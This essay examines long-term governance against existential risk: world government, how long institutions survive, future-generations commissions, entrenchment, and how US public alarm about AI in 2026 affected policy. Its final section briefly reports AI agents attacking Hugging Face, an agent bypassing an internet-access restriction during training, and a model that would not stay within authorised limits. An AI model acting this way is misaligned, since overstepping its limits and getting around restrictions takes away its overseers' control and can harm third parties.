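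The recent trend is away from a single world government. The UN began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because the European empires broke up. The Soviet Union became fifteen countries in 1991. Conquest created most large states in the past, but since 1945 it has hardly ever eliminated a state. The European Union is the best example of states pooling power by consent, but its members have kept their armies, and Britain left in 2020.

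These facts count less against Bostrom's trend than against a simple count of states, since the world can have both more countries and more international bodies. They are a bigger problem for Wendt, because the desire for recognition often makes people want their own state, as it did when Indians and Algerians sought recognition by leaving an empire. Wendt can reply that equal states are a necessary stage before a world state, but then both unions and break-ups support his theory, and it becomes hard to say what would count against it. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the choices and conditions that might make it possible.

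Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, one that took two hundred years would be too late for the existential dangers Ord expects this century.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. *What the Future Holds* summarises his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, where he observes that the worst totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao.

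Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. To keep up with freer rivals, the state has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn weakens their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no outside world for its leaders to learn from. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He considers the main technological danger to be anything that helps solve the problem of succession, such as a drug that stopped a dictator from ageing.

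80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* connects his argument with Ord's category of a dystopia that a few people impose and nobody can undo.

In his chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number never falls. These are guesses, but comparing them with Ord's shows what the disagreement depends on.

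Suppose a world government cut other existential risks from Ord's one in six per century to 1%. The chance of getting through ten centuries without a catastrophe of either kind would be about 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, or 68%, far better than the 16% for separate states that left the risk at one in six. But separate states could match the 68% by reducing their risk to slightly under 4% per century. The case for a world government therefore depends on separate states remaining extremely dangerous and on a world government being very good at its job. The 25% risk also includes worlds that a conqueror unified, so the figure for a voluntary federation might be lower.

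A single authority can do great harm without being tyrannical. In 1948 Stalin's government banned genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko. Biologists elsewhere carried on, and the contrast between their results and Lysenko's helped Soviet scientists restore the subject in the 1960s. If a world government had made the same mistake, there would have been no foreign results to expose it. Bostrom accepts this objection and says such a world order has a "single point of failure".

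The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad, and that voters, who already know little about their national governments, would know even less about a global one.

Trying to create a world government could also start a war. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Bostrom notes that one superpower dominant enough to impose its will would in theory be enough if the only aim were to prevent devastation. Its rivals would probably not accept such dominance peacefully.

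### Ostrom's many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent her career studying how people manage shared resources without a central authority. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Swiss villagers, Japanese foresters and Spanish irrigators who had done this for centuries by making their own rules. Many economists had assumed that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government takes control or someone owns it privately. The successful groups decided clearly who could use the resource, let users help write the rules, watched one another, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. In larger systems, local groups were nested inside regional ones.

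Elinor Ostrom called an arrangement with many overlapping centres of authority "polycentric". In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and companies could start cutting emissions without waiting for a world treaty. Many cuts bring local benefits such as cleaner air, and different places can try different policies and copy what works. She acknowledged that some would benefit from others' cuts without making their own, and that polluting firms might move elsewhere.

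This suits a danger that builds up from many people's small contributions. A fishery can survive a few poachers long enough for the village to catch them. But a light punishment for a first offence makes no sense if that offence is releasing a virus that kills billions, and people can't learn from a failed experiment if it causes extinction.

Overlapping authorities still have one advantage against a lone attacker, who has to get past all of them. Suppose a plotter must deceive a DNA supplier, an employer, a bank, a customs service and the police, and each independently catches 70% of plots. About one plot in 400 would get through (0.3⁵). A single authority that caught 99% would miss one in 100. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, since one lie might work on several.

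Neither system would be nearly good enough for Bostrom's worst case. If 8,000 people each tried once, around 20 would get past the five checks and 80 past the single authority. A system could miss no more than about one attempt in 11,500 to have even odds of stopping them all. A world government would have to meet the same standard, and national governments have had a monopoly on legitimate force for centuries and still fail to prevent murder. Most of the protection would come from the extreme policing, and the world government's role would be to make sure every country had it.

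Polycentric systems can partly deal with countries that refuse to cooperate. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 governments and regional bodies, sets standards against money laundering and blacklists countries that don't meet them, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to the standards, though no world authority can compel them. North Korea has been on the blacklist for years and still launders stolen cryptocurrency. This kind of pressure works on countries that want to trade, which makes it useful against money laundering, but it would not be enough to protect against a virus that could kill billions, because a single country that held out could cause the catastrophe.

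Whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe depends on what the defector needs. If a weapon requires rare materials, specialised machines or a huge data centre, a few countries can control the supply, and overlapping authorities or a narrow body like Baruch's could manage the risk. If it requires only common equipment and published knowledge, those institutions probably could not, and improving defences or delaying the weapon's discovery would be safer than relying on any government to catch every defector. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent devastation, so even accepting it fully gives no reason to let a world body control taxes, schools or courts.

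## Can a commitment last for centuries?

A few commitments have lasted for centuries, but most laws and public bodies don't last nearly that long. A policy with a 1% chance of repeal each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and only a 5% chance of lasting three. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, those figures are 90% and 74%. Humanity may need several centuries to reduce existential risk to a safe level, so a safeguard that looks secure from one election to the next could still disappear long before then.

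| Yearly chance of repeal | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 2.6% | About 1 in 60,000 | Less than 1 in 80 million |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |

The top row is roughly the rate at which countries replace their constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, though the publisher's description of the book gives nine. The University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007) gives an average of 16 years, with about 10 for a typical African constitution and 12.4 for Latin America. Constitutions last longer in Western Europe and North America, where the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 that lasted 43 years on average. None of these figures is near a century, though a new constitution often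 keeps many of the old one's rights and institutions.

### Why the yearly chance isn't constant

If the risk of ending were always 3.6% a year, a constitution would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of lasting as long as the American one, which took effect in 1789. Its survival suggests that the risk varies widely between countries and over time. New constitutions are the most fragile, and Ginsburg told the University of Illinois that there is "a lot of infant mortality". Wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions, and ambitious leaders are a principal threat to them, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton argued in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007).

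An average repeal rate can therefore mislead. Suppose half of all safeguards have a 5% yearly chance of repeal and the other half 0.1%. About 46% would last a century, nearly all of them from the lower-risk half. Applying the average rate of about 2.6% to every safeguard would predict that only 7–8% last that long. Getting a safeguard into the lower-risk group matters far more than slightly lowering the average.

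Repeal isn't always final. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it for good in 1848. If governments repealed a safeguard after an average of 33 years and took ten years to restore it, it would be in force about 77% of the time but would have only a 5% chance of lasting a century without a break. That would be good enough for most policies, but it is less reassuring for existential risk, because a catastrophe during a gap would be permanent.

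### Bodies that speak for future people

Several countries have created an official or committee to represent people who don't yet exist. Their duties are more practical than anything in the UN's Declaration on Future Generations.

| Body | Powers | Money and staff | Results | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2001 | See every bill, demand information, take time to prepare an opinion | Its own line in parliament's budget | Worked on coastal protection and compulsory pensions | No successor after 2006; parliament abolished the post in 2010 |
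| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008 | Investigate complaints, comment on bills, take part in court cases | Its own office, with a few dozen staff | Investigated many environmental complaints | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Hold inquiries and answer the government's report on the future | 17 members of parliament and a few staff | Makes parliament discuss long-term issues every term | Permanent since 2000 |
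| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Review public bodies, which must respond to recommendations | About £1.5 million a year and 20 staff | Opposed a motorway that ministers cancelled in 2019 | Still operating after ten years |

According to the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), parliament's committees had to invite Israel's commissioner to debates on any bill he thought important for future generations, and give him reasonable time to prepare. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, although a minister could withhold them on security grounds.

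The commissioner's right to enough time to review a bill meant that he could delay it. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* notes that the World Future Council, a campaigning organisation, regarded this as an informal veto. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that he used the power rarely and behind the scenes because, he said, delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". Members of parliament still complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work.

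Hungary's government merged four separate ombudsmen into one office rather than singling out its commissioner, and OpenSanctions, a database of public officials, lists the post that remains as a deputy commissioner. The Hungarian case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that strong powers provoke abolition. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers John and MacAskill, takes the Israeli and Hungarian cases to mean that powerful bodies are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle.

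A body with no power to block anything can also disappear. John and MacAskill praise the US Office of Technology Assessment, which began advising Congress in 1972 and produced 750 studies. Congress closed it in 1995, even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey found its reports useful or very useful. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

A change of majority fits these three cases better than how strong the institutions' powers were. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment the year after Republicans won both chambers. Hungary merged its ombudsmen after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010. All six sponsors of the Israeli law belonged to one small party, Shinui. It lost every seat in the 2006 election, just as the commissioner's term was ending.

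Finland's committee has survived many changes of government, probably helped by having members from both government and opposition parties. The Welsh commissioner's first decade is weaker evidence of durability, because Labour led the Welsh government for nearly all of it. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a body's powers from the effect of cross-party support, but a new body should probably seek sponsors in every large party before it asks for a veto.

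These bodies also had vague aims. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, studied four of them and found that none worked with a precise definition of "future generations". Most of their work concerned pollution, planning and pensions. A body could do this well for a century and still contribute little to preventing extinction.

Abolition may not be permanent. The Knesset bill *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021) would have brought back the Israeli commission, given the commissioner a single seven-year term, and required every government or private bill to state its effect on future generations. Similar bills came before the two previous parliaments. None seems to have passed, but the sponsors had the old law's text to start from.

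### John and MacAskill's reforms

John and MacAskill blame short-term politics on a lack of information about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and institutions that reward quick results. They propose four reforms, the last only as a distant possibility.

They first propose research institutes inside government that would choose their own subjects and report publicly on long-term trends. A futures assembly of 50–250 randomly chosen citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Its members would serve for about two years on salaries like those of legislators. Lawmakers would also have to publish posterity impact statements describing the expected long-term effects of their proposals. A British bill introduced by Lord Bird would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead, but it never became law.

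The fourth reform is an upper house of parliament that represents only future generations and must approve every law. John and MacAskill would choose its members mostly by lot and set their pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions had turned out. In one version, a later upper house would judge the earlier one, knowing that its own successors would judge it.

The pension scheme is ingenious, but it can motivate members only during their lifetimes. A 40-year-old legislator can collect a pension for perhaps 50 years, so a decision meant to last three centuries would depend on six or more successive judgements. If each house's values shifted slightly, members would not be rewarded for protecting the original aim. The houses also might not correct a mistake they all shared.

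Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the best precedent for the futures assembly. It had 100 members, and its recommendations led to a referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. But Irish politicians had asked the assembly for advice on a few questions they were ready to decide. Fewer politicians might listen to a permanent assembly that set its own agenda.

Critics mainly object that nobody knows enough about the distant future for these bodies to be useful. Patel, in *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, points out that many experts in the 1970s expected world oil production to peak by the 1990s. He thinks a government institute for the long term would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, which would have made heating and transport more expensive for poor people. But new technology made more oil available. Another reader took the opposite view of a similar scare,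 arguing that fears of overpopulation were reasonable at the time because nobody could count on new varieties of wheat and rice to feed everyone.

The objection works better against detailed plans than against preparation for a known kind of danger. We can see that a stock of protective equipment would help in a pandemic without predicting the economy of 2300. The objection is strong against posterity statements that cover centuries, since officials could defend almost any forecast. In the same discussion, readers compared these statements with American environmental reviews, which almost anyone can challenge in court, and suggested making one agency responsible so that a government could dismiss its head for unreasonable decisions. That would reduce delay but also give a hostile government an easy way to end the policy.

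### Commitments that did last

Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drain low-lying land, are among the oldest public bodies in Europe. Rijnland, the board for the area around Leiden, received a charter in 1255 and still operates. The boards hold their own elections and levy their own taxes, so they don't have to compete with hospitals and schools for money from the national budget. Residents would soon notice if the pumps stopped. The boards have also changed a great deal, with mergers reducing their number from more than 2,500 around 1950 to 21 today.

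Even the institutions that maintained the Dutch dikes neglected a rare danger. Engineers had warned that many dikes were too low, but war and expense delayed the work of raising them, and in 1953 a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Everyday maintenance had kept the institutions going but had not prepared them for the worst storm.

The Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war, began in 1864 with a treaty among a dozen states. Governments rewrote them in 1906, 1929 and 1949, and every state has now joined. Armies teach the rules to their soldiers, and the Red Cross cites them when it asks to visit prisoners. Each side in a war has some reason to treat its captives well, because the other side may hold captives too. States often break the rules, but they seldom claim that the rules apply to no one.

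The ban on slavery relies more on moral teaching. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania became the last country to do so in 1981. Abolition also weakened its opponents, because slaveholders lost the property they had been defending. Freed people and their descendants, meanwhile, had strong reason to resist a return to slavery. The ban is still not fully effective, and the International Labour Organization estimated that almost 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

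Protection against existential risk lacks most of these supports. Unlike freed slaves, people whom a safeguard saves from extinction never find out that it helped them. But safeguards can get regular use if governments attach them to an everyday service. A laboratory network that tests for influenza every winter keeps its staff, equipment and public support through decades when no engineered virus appears. The Dutch flood suggests that such a network would also need a separate budget and a legal standard for rare disasters, or routine work would crowd out preparation for them.

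Studying only survivors can easily mislead. If 1,000 commitments each had a 1% yearly chance of ending, about 50 would last three centuries by luck alone, and a historian could probably find something those 50 had in common. English monasteries had the same kind of independent income that protected the water boards, as well as daily routines and moral teaching, and many had lasted for centuries. Henry VIII still closed some 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540, largely because he wanted their wealth.

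The constitutional research is better evidence because it also covers constitutions that failed. Elkins and colleagues conclude that good design can substantially lower a constitution's risk of failing. They report that constitutions tend to last longer when more groups help make them and when they are more detailed and easier to amend. The finding about amendment counts against trying to make a safeguard permanent by making it difficult to change.

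### Locking a commitment in

Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule or body hard for later governments to undo. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, distinguishes devices that move decisions to independent bodies from devices that bind elected officials to rules. A central bank is one such body, and a constitutional limit on debt is one such rule.

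Entrenchment helps because a single hostile majority could otherwise repeal a safeguard that took decades to build. Suppose each new parliament, elected every four years, has a 4% chance of wanting to repeal a safeguard. The safeguard then has a 36% chance of lasting a century. If two parliaments in a row must vote for repeal, as Sweden requires for constitutional changes, and the second agrees with the first half the time, that chance rises to about 60%. People may also be more willing to pay for a long project when they trust later governments to finish it. John and MacAskill list the lack of such trust as one cause of short-term policy.

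Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead should not rule the living. In 1789 he calculated from life expectancy tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and proposed that constitutions should expire that often. By coincidence, Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions typically last that long. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, distinguishes two worries about long-lived constitutions: later generations may be worse off under outdated rules, and they lose some of their right to govern themselves.

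The American constitution shows how entrenchment can protect a serious wrong. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment to protect slavery in the states from federal interference for ever. Its supporters presumably thought they were securing the country's future, but too few states ratified it.

Gregory and Maheshwari, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that institutions built for the very long term would replace democracy. They think such institutions would need permanence, irreversible decisions, rule by experts, protection from voters and priority for future people. In one of their examples, the constitution requires a 90% majority to alter rules on AI safety, and voters in 2075 who consider the rules mistaken have almost no way to change them. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that humanity's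 survival might justify such institutions, but say supporters should admit the harm to democracy.

This argument is strong against a body whose decisions no future majority can reverse, but much weaker against research institutes and assemblies that only give advice. John and MacAskill's upper house falls in between. The argument also covers all entrenched rules alike, though some are much easier to justify to the people they bind. A rule that fixes spending on one kind of vaccine for a century takes choices away from later voters, whereas a rule against releasing a self-spreading virus that might kill everyone keeps their choices open, since extinction would end self-government.

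Governments can also use entrenchment to keep influence after they lose power. Before Fidesz lost power in Hungary in 2026, it put officials in charge of bodies responsible for constitutional review, elections and fundamental rights. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, says these officials have the power to obstruct a new government, even one with a strong mandate. The deputy commissioner for future generations works in one of these bodies, the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

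The same case shows that a two-thirds requirement protects a rule only until an opponent wins two thirds of the seats. Gizińska reports in *Technocratic renewal* that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has a constitutional majority, which lets his party rewrite the entrenched rules. He announced plans to remove the president by amending the constitution, and the European Commission (2026) says that further amendments on checks and balances are under consideration.

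### Renewal by each generation

A generation can try to persuade its successors instead of binding them. Shinto priests and carpenters have rebuilt the Ise Shrine in Japan about every twenty years since the seventh century. Each rebuilding lets older carpenters train younger ones. Civil wars stopped the work for more than a century, but a later generation resumed it.

Teaching alone may not be enough. Václav Fanta and colleagues examined 1,293 settlements founded along a Czech river system over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people built new settlements in safer places, but the second generation built closer to the water again. Modern schools and written records may preserve a warning better than medieval villages did, but lessons about existential risk would have to come from near misses and smaller disasters.

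Scheduled reviews give each generation a reason to look at the danger again, and a rule that stays in force during those reviews can change without disappearing through neglect. If a safeguard instead expires every 25 years unless governments renew it, and they do so 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of lasting a century and a 28% chance of lasting three centuries. New START had an end date and lapsed when the United States and Russia failed to replace it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and kept a review every five years.

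The best arrangement is probably to entrench a narrow ban on irreversible harm and a duty to review the ban, and to leave budgets, methods and technical limits to ordinary votes. A later government would have to explain in public why it wanted to drop the ban, but it could fix a bad rule without a constitutional crisis.

Keeping copies of an institution in several countries would also help. If five countries each kept a research centre with an independent 1% yearly chance of closing, there would be a 90% chance that at least one lasted a century, and countries reopening their own centres could learn from it. But a ban that every country must obey is less likely to last when more countries are involved. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 1% yearly chance of abandoning such a ban, the chance that all nine kept it for a century would be about 1 in 8,500. Such a ban would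 therefore need a quick way to bring back a state that leaves.

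## Has public alarm about AI changed policy?

Public alarm about AI has changed some local policy in the United States but very little national law. By late 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, and voters in dozens of places had restricted data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems. Congress had passed no law limiting how powerful those systems may become. Most of the year's other policy changes probably owed more to incidents, company decisions and lobbying than to the public.

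AI is a useful test of whether public concern leads to new laws, because expert warnings, alarming incidents and a national election all happened within about six months.

### How the worry spread

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement asked for no particular policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

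In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

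The warnings continued after the November elections. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, according to the campaigning news site Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and people in London joined a March Against AI Extinction.

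In a September poll for the news site Politico, about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings about AI, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The suspicion of marketing may be reasonable, since companies might exaggerate how powerful their products are.

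### What the polls found

Concern was widespread before the incidents of summer 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that six in ten registered voters said in January that the use of AI was moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults in an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

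The last two polls used different wording and samples, so they can't measure a small change in the number of people worried about AI, but they would probably show a large one. If policy changed in the autumn of 2026, a rise in that number is unlikely to be the reason, though worried people may have come to care more.

Politico's poll had the most direct question about extinction. Public First, a London research company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September, days after Amodei's essay. It asked them how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and whether development should pause because AI is already "good enough" or continue because of the benefits.

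| | All adults | Harris voters in 2024 | Trump voters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 13% | 16% |

The 63% includes 17% who said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. People can use these words for different probabilities. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of extinction from all causes this century at 5%, which one person might call a moderate risk and another might call very small.

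Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, immediately after Politico's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most preferred to slow it down. Politico's respondents had to choose between a pause and carrying on, so many of the 48% may have wanted something in between.

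The same thing happens with questions about competition. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Yet most people in the CBS poll said America must develop AI faster than China. In Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Many people evidently want both caution and a lead over China, and a politician could cite a poll to justify prioritizing either.

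Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and majorities in several countries said falling behind was acceptable if it meant a safer approach. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, Irtafax reports, and Americans were more likely than most to think so.

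All six countries are rich Western democracies, so the poll doesn't measure opinion in China or India. The British result also shows how much prompting matters. Only 9% of British adults named AI in Rethink Priorities' open question of 2024, but nearly two thirds saw at least a moderate risk when a pollster named it two years later. Some of that gap may be a real change in opinion, but the two questions are too different to say how much.

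### A worry that seldom decides votes

Before the midterm elections, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first at 84%. The share for AI was 54% among voters backing Democrats and 34% among those backing Republicans.

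Voters could rate any number of the 16 issues as very important, and the average issue got that rating from 51% of them. AI got it from 44%, a little below average but just ahead of environment and climate policy at 41%, which has had a mass movement behind it for decades.

AI did much worse when people had to choose among issues. Pew also asked voters, without giving them a list, what they most wanted candidates to talk about. According to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, 29% named the economy, and ethics in government came second with 9%. AI therefore got at most 9%. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

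Gallup's October survey is less informative because it is unclear whether it asked about AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led voters' priorities. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* says that Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters about 11 topics, but it names only six, and AI is not one of them. Climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, so if AI was one of the other five topics, at least 29% said the same of AI.

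These figures cover every worry about AI, including jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, so the share who voted mainly to prevent extinction must be even smaller. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

The Associated Press reports that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Voters who want strict rules but see no difference between the parties have little reason to change their vote over AI.

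### Data centres on the ballot

Voters did act on data centres near their homes. On 3 November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres in the United States, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

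In August 2026 survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans about data centres in their community, and 65% opposed them, including 52% of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons people wrote in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common (28%). Others included quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI or the industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%).

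Judging by these answers, the votes were mostly about water, noise and money. But Persily thinks that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the data centres, and Buchanan's focus groups described them as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Local votes on data centres give a say to people who feel that AI is changing their lives without their consent and who have no vote on superintelligence.

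The restrictions do little to reduce existential risk. A company turned away by one county can build in another, and making a data centre smaller doesn't make the models it runs safer. Enough restrictions might slow the growth of computing power and make training more expensive. The national moratorium on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would do this far more effectively.

### Did AI help the Democrats win?

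Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. For example, Gina Hinojosa, running for governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, running for the Senate in Ohio, both appealed to voters' unease about data centres and defeated Republican incumbents (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

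The survey behind the Talking Points Memo article found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have won votes, but doesn't prove it. The survey measured voting intentions in August, and people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them.

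Other explanations are at least as strong. Voters were unhappy about prices and the war in Iran, and Miller and colleagues describe a national climate that strongly disfavoured Republicans. One Democratic adviser mentioned two governors to Newsweek, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. Both had grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott, a Republican, lost and Shapiro, a Democrat, won. AI probably helped some Democrats slightly, and one voter in a hundred can decide a close race, but the election would have gone badly for Republicans even if AI had not been an issue.

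Two political groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First (the American group, not the London pollster), which is partly funded by Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports their results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
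|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The first group's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covered only competitive races. The side backed by crypto and AI industry groups had lost nine of the twelve races with a declared result by the next morning.

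Money seems to have mattered more in the primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind his state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost his congressional primary in June. After his loss, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

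Campaign spending also doesn't guarantee that a candidate will support the policies its funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

### What changed, and what probably caused it

The timing of each policy change gives some evidence of its cause, and so does comparing its terms with what the public, the companies and the experts were asking for. The judgements in the middle column are rough because the changes usually had several causes.

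| Change | Likeliest cause | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres, November 2026 | Public pressure | Mostly nearer harms |
| Pauses by AI companies, August and September 2026 | Incidents, followed by company choice | Loss of human control |
| Voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | Incidents and company choice, with an election near | Possibly both |
| California and New York laws on the most capable models, 2025 | Committed legislators; lobbying weakened both laws | Catastrophes, including loss of control |
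| Delays to Europe's AI Act, July 2026 | Lobbying and fear of falling behind | Mostly nearer harms |
| Bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Expert warnings and public concern | Extinction, but it has not become law |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September one of its agents bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Each decision followed a specific failure, and no law required any of them, so incidents and company choice explain them better than public opinion does. OpenAI's employees may also have influenced these decisions, as they did over Brockman's donation.

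These pauses address loss of control more directly than anything a government did in 2026. But a company can end a pause it started, and its competitors may not pause. Semafor reported that in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

On 29 September Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

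Public opinion may have influenced the timing. The election was five weeks away, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. He had rejected guardrails earlier that month. But the terms resemble what the companies were already offering. Amodei had committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman had promised to match him. The public wanted human control of AI but got a promise of audits from the companies, which would choose how to carry them out. Good auditors could still find dangerous behaviour before a release, which would help against both extinction and lesser harms.

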